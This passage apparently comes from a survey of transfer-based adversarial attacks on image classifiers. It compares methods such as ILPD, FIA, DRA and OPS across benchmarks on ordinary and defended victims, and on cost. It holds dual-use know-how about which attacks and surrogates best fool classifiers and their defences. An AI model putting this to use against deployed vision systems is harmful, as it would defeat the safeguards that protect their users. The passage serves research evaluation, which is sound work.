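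| Objective | I-FGSM, pixel limit | Strong start, pixel limit | I-FGSM, length limit | Strong start, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 91.6 | 42.4 | 92.6 | 55.5 |
| TAP | 91.3 | 51.5 | 95.2 | 72.7 |
| ILA++ | 79.9 | 41.5 | 89.1 | 60.6 |
| FIA | 80.1 | 54.1 | 85.3 | 64.1 |

The better starting point strengthens the attack far more than any of the hidden-layer objectives. When the change to each pixel is limited, adding ILA++ helps little, while TAP weakens the attack by 9 points and FIA by 12. When the perturbation's overall length is limited instead, all three objectives weaken the attack. FIA weakens it by only 2.5 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 38.2%, but by 24 points with EfficientNetV2. Li and colleagues reached the same general conclusions on 15 further victims that were not used for tuning.

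TA-Bench's small perturbation budget may put FIA at a disadvantage. Its 8/255 is half of what FIA and NAA used in their original papers. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 30 transfer attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that these two generally need larger budgets to stay strong. But both also did poorly in the 2026 benchmark, which used a larger budget, so the budget is at most part of the explanation.

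In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues also tested three attacks that average many gradients, including TAIG. They compared each with a plain attack that made the same random changes to the image and computed the same number of gradients. The plain versions transferred better in all three cases, which suggests that most of the benefit came from varying the image and averaging the gradients, not from the idea each attack is named for. FIA and NAA also average gradients over altered copies of the image, but Li and colleagues did not run this comparison on them.

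### Beside other kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues sort attacks by what each attack changes. The table lists the highest-scoring attack in five of their six categories, with its score in per cent. It omits the sixth category, attacks on several surrogates at once, which have an obvious advantage.

| What the attacker changes | Best attack | Seven ordinary victims | Five defences | All 13, with surrogate |
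|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input image | OPS | 96.5 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| The surrogate network | DRA | 88.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 |
| The gradient calculation | MEF | 86.7 | 60.3 | 77.5 |
| A generator's training | LTP | 87.5 | 52.7 | 75.1 |
| The objective | BFA | 80.7 | 52.3 | 71.1 |

OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate, and MEF looks for perturbations that stay effective when the image changes slightly. OPS is far ahead of the other input transformations, the best of which, L2T, averages 76.4%. Input transformations as a group therefore lead BFA by much less than OPS does.

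The 2026 benchmark doesn't class LTP as a feature-level attack, but LTP's generator learns from feature distance. Counted as one, LTP has the benchmark's best feature-level result, ahead of BFA. Its score depends heavily on the protocol. LTP fooled the benchmark's Swin 94.1% of the time, but in TA-Bench, with half the budget and a ResNet-152 surrogate, Swin-B kept 80.3% accuracy against it. The strong starting point reduced the same Swin-B to 50.2% accuracy.

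Wang and colleagues' caution against ranking attacks across categories also applies here, because the order can change when an attacker combines methods. In TA-Bench, DRA was one of the strongest additions to I-FGSM, lowering accuracy from 87.8% to 48.6% with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Adding it to the strong starting point weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 51.1%.

An attacker therefore needs to know how much a hidden-layer objective adds to a good input transformation. The 2026 benchmark does not test such combinations. The most encouraging result is still from Li and colleagues, who reached a 63.23% success rate by combining ILPD with DI²-FGSM, six points more than with ILPD alone. On ConvNeXt, adding ILPD raised the success rate of DI²-FGSM from 29.8% to 53.4%. It also raised the rate of Admix, which blends other images into the input, from 15.1% to 47.9%.

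These gains are much larger than those of ILA++, FIA and NAA in TA-Bench, possibly because ILPD keeps the classifier g instead of replacing it with a linear function. But the comparison is uneven because DI²-FGSM makes only one kind of random change. TA-Bench does not include ILPD, and testing ILPD on TA-Bench's strong starting point would show whether the advantage holds.

### Defended victims

The average over the five defences hides large differences between them. BFA fooled the network behind Liao and colleagues' denoiser 78.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for MI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained victim, the eleven attacks in the first table all scored between 39.3% and 45.0%.

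Even those rates overstate the attacks' effect. The benchmark's formula counts photographs that the victim would have misclassified anyway, and adversarially trained networks make many such mistakes. The lowest score of any untargeted attack on this victim is 38.4%, so most of the 40% or so probably comes from errors the victim would make without the perturbation. RPA, the best of the eleven, scores 4.4 points higher than MI-FGSM. Randomised smoothing shows a similar pattern, with scores of 26.2% for I-FGSM and 33.2% for RPA.

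Li and colleagues also found that ILPD modestly outperformed I-FGSM against defences at 8/255. ILPD fooled a smoothed ResNet-50 12.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for I-FGSM, and an adversarially robust transformer 11.9% of the time, compared with 10.6%. Against the purifying network NRP, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% for I-FGSM.

Against the adversarially trained victim, changing the surrogate works better than changing the objective. DRA reached 70.8% on this victim in the 2026 benchmark. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial images transfer better between networks trained with the same strategy. The victim may have learned to rely on different features from an ordinary ResNet-50, so disturbing the ResNet-50's hidden features may affect it less.

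### Cost per image

Attacks that run for ten steps can compute very different numbers of gradients, from 10 in total for ILPD to 310 for the published form of FMAA. Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, but their own benchmark includes no timings and doesn't limit the number of gradients.

Using more gradients does not reliably improve transfer. FMAA uses over four times as many as RPA but scores 13 points lower on the ordinary victims. ILPD scores higher than both, and if the benchmark ran it in its published form, it used ten gradients per image. It would then have the best trade-off between transfer and computation among the attacks that optimise each image separately. LTP needs even less computation per image once the attacker has trained its generator.

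Choosing surrogates also takes effort, which a benchmark with one fixed surrogate cannot measure. *TransferBench* examines this for attacks that use several surrogates and a few queries to the victim. It finds that earlier evaluations were biased towards optimistic scenarios because they neglected the choice of surrogates, robust victims and whether the queries were needed. In TA-Bench, the surrogate mattered a great deal even without queries. With the same 100 gradients per image, the strong starting point left victims with 32.7% accuracy when the surrogate was ViT-B and 58.6% when it was Inception-v3.
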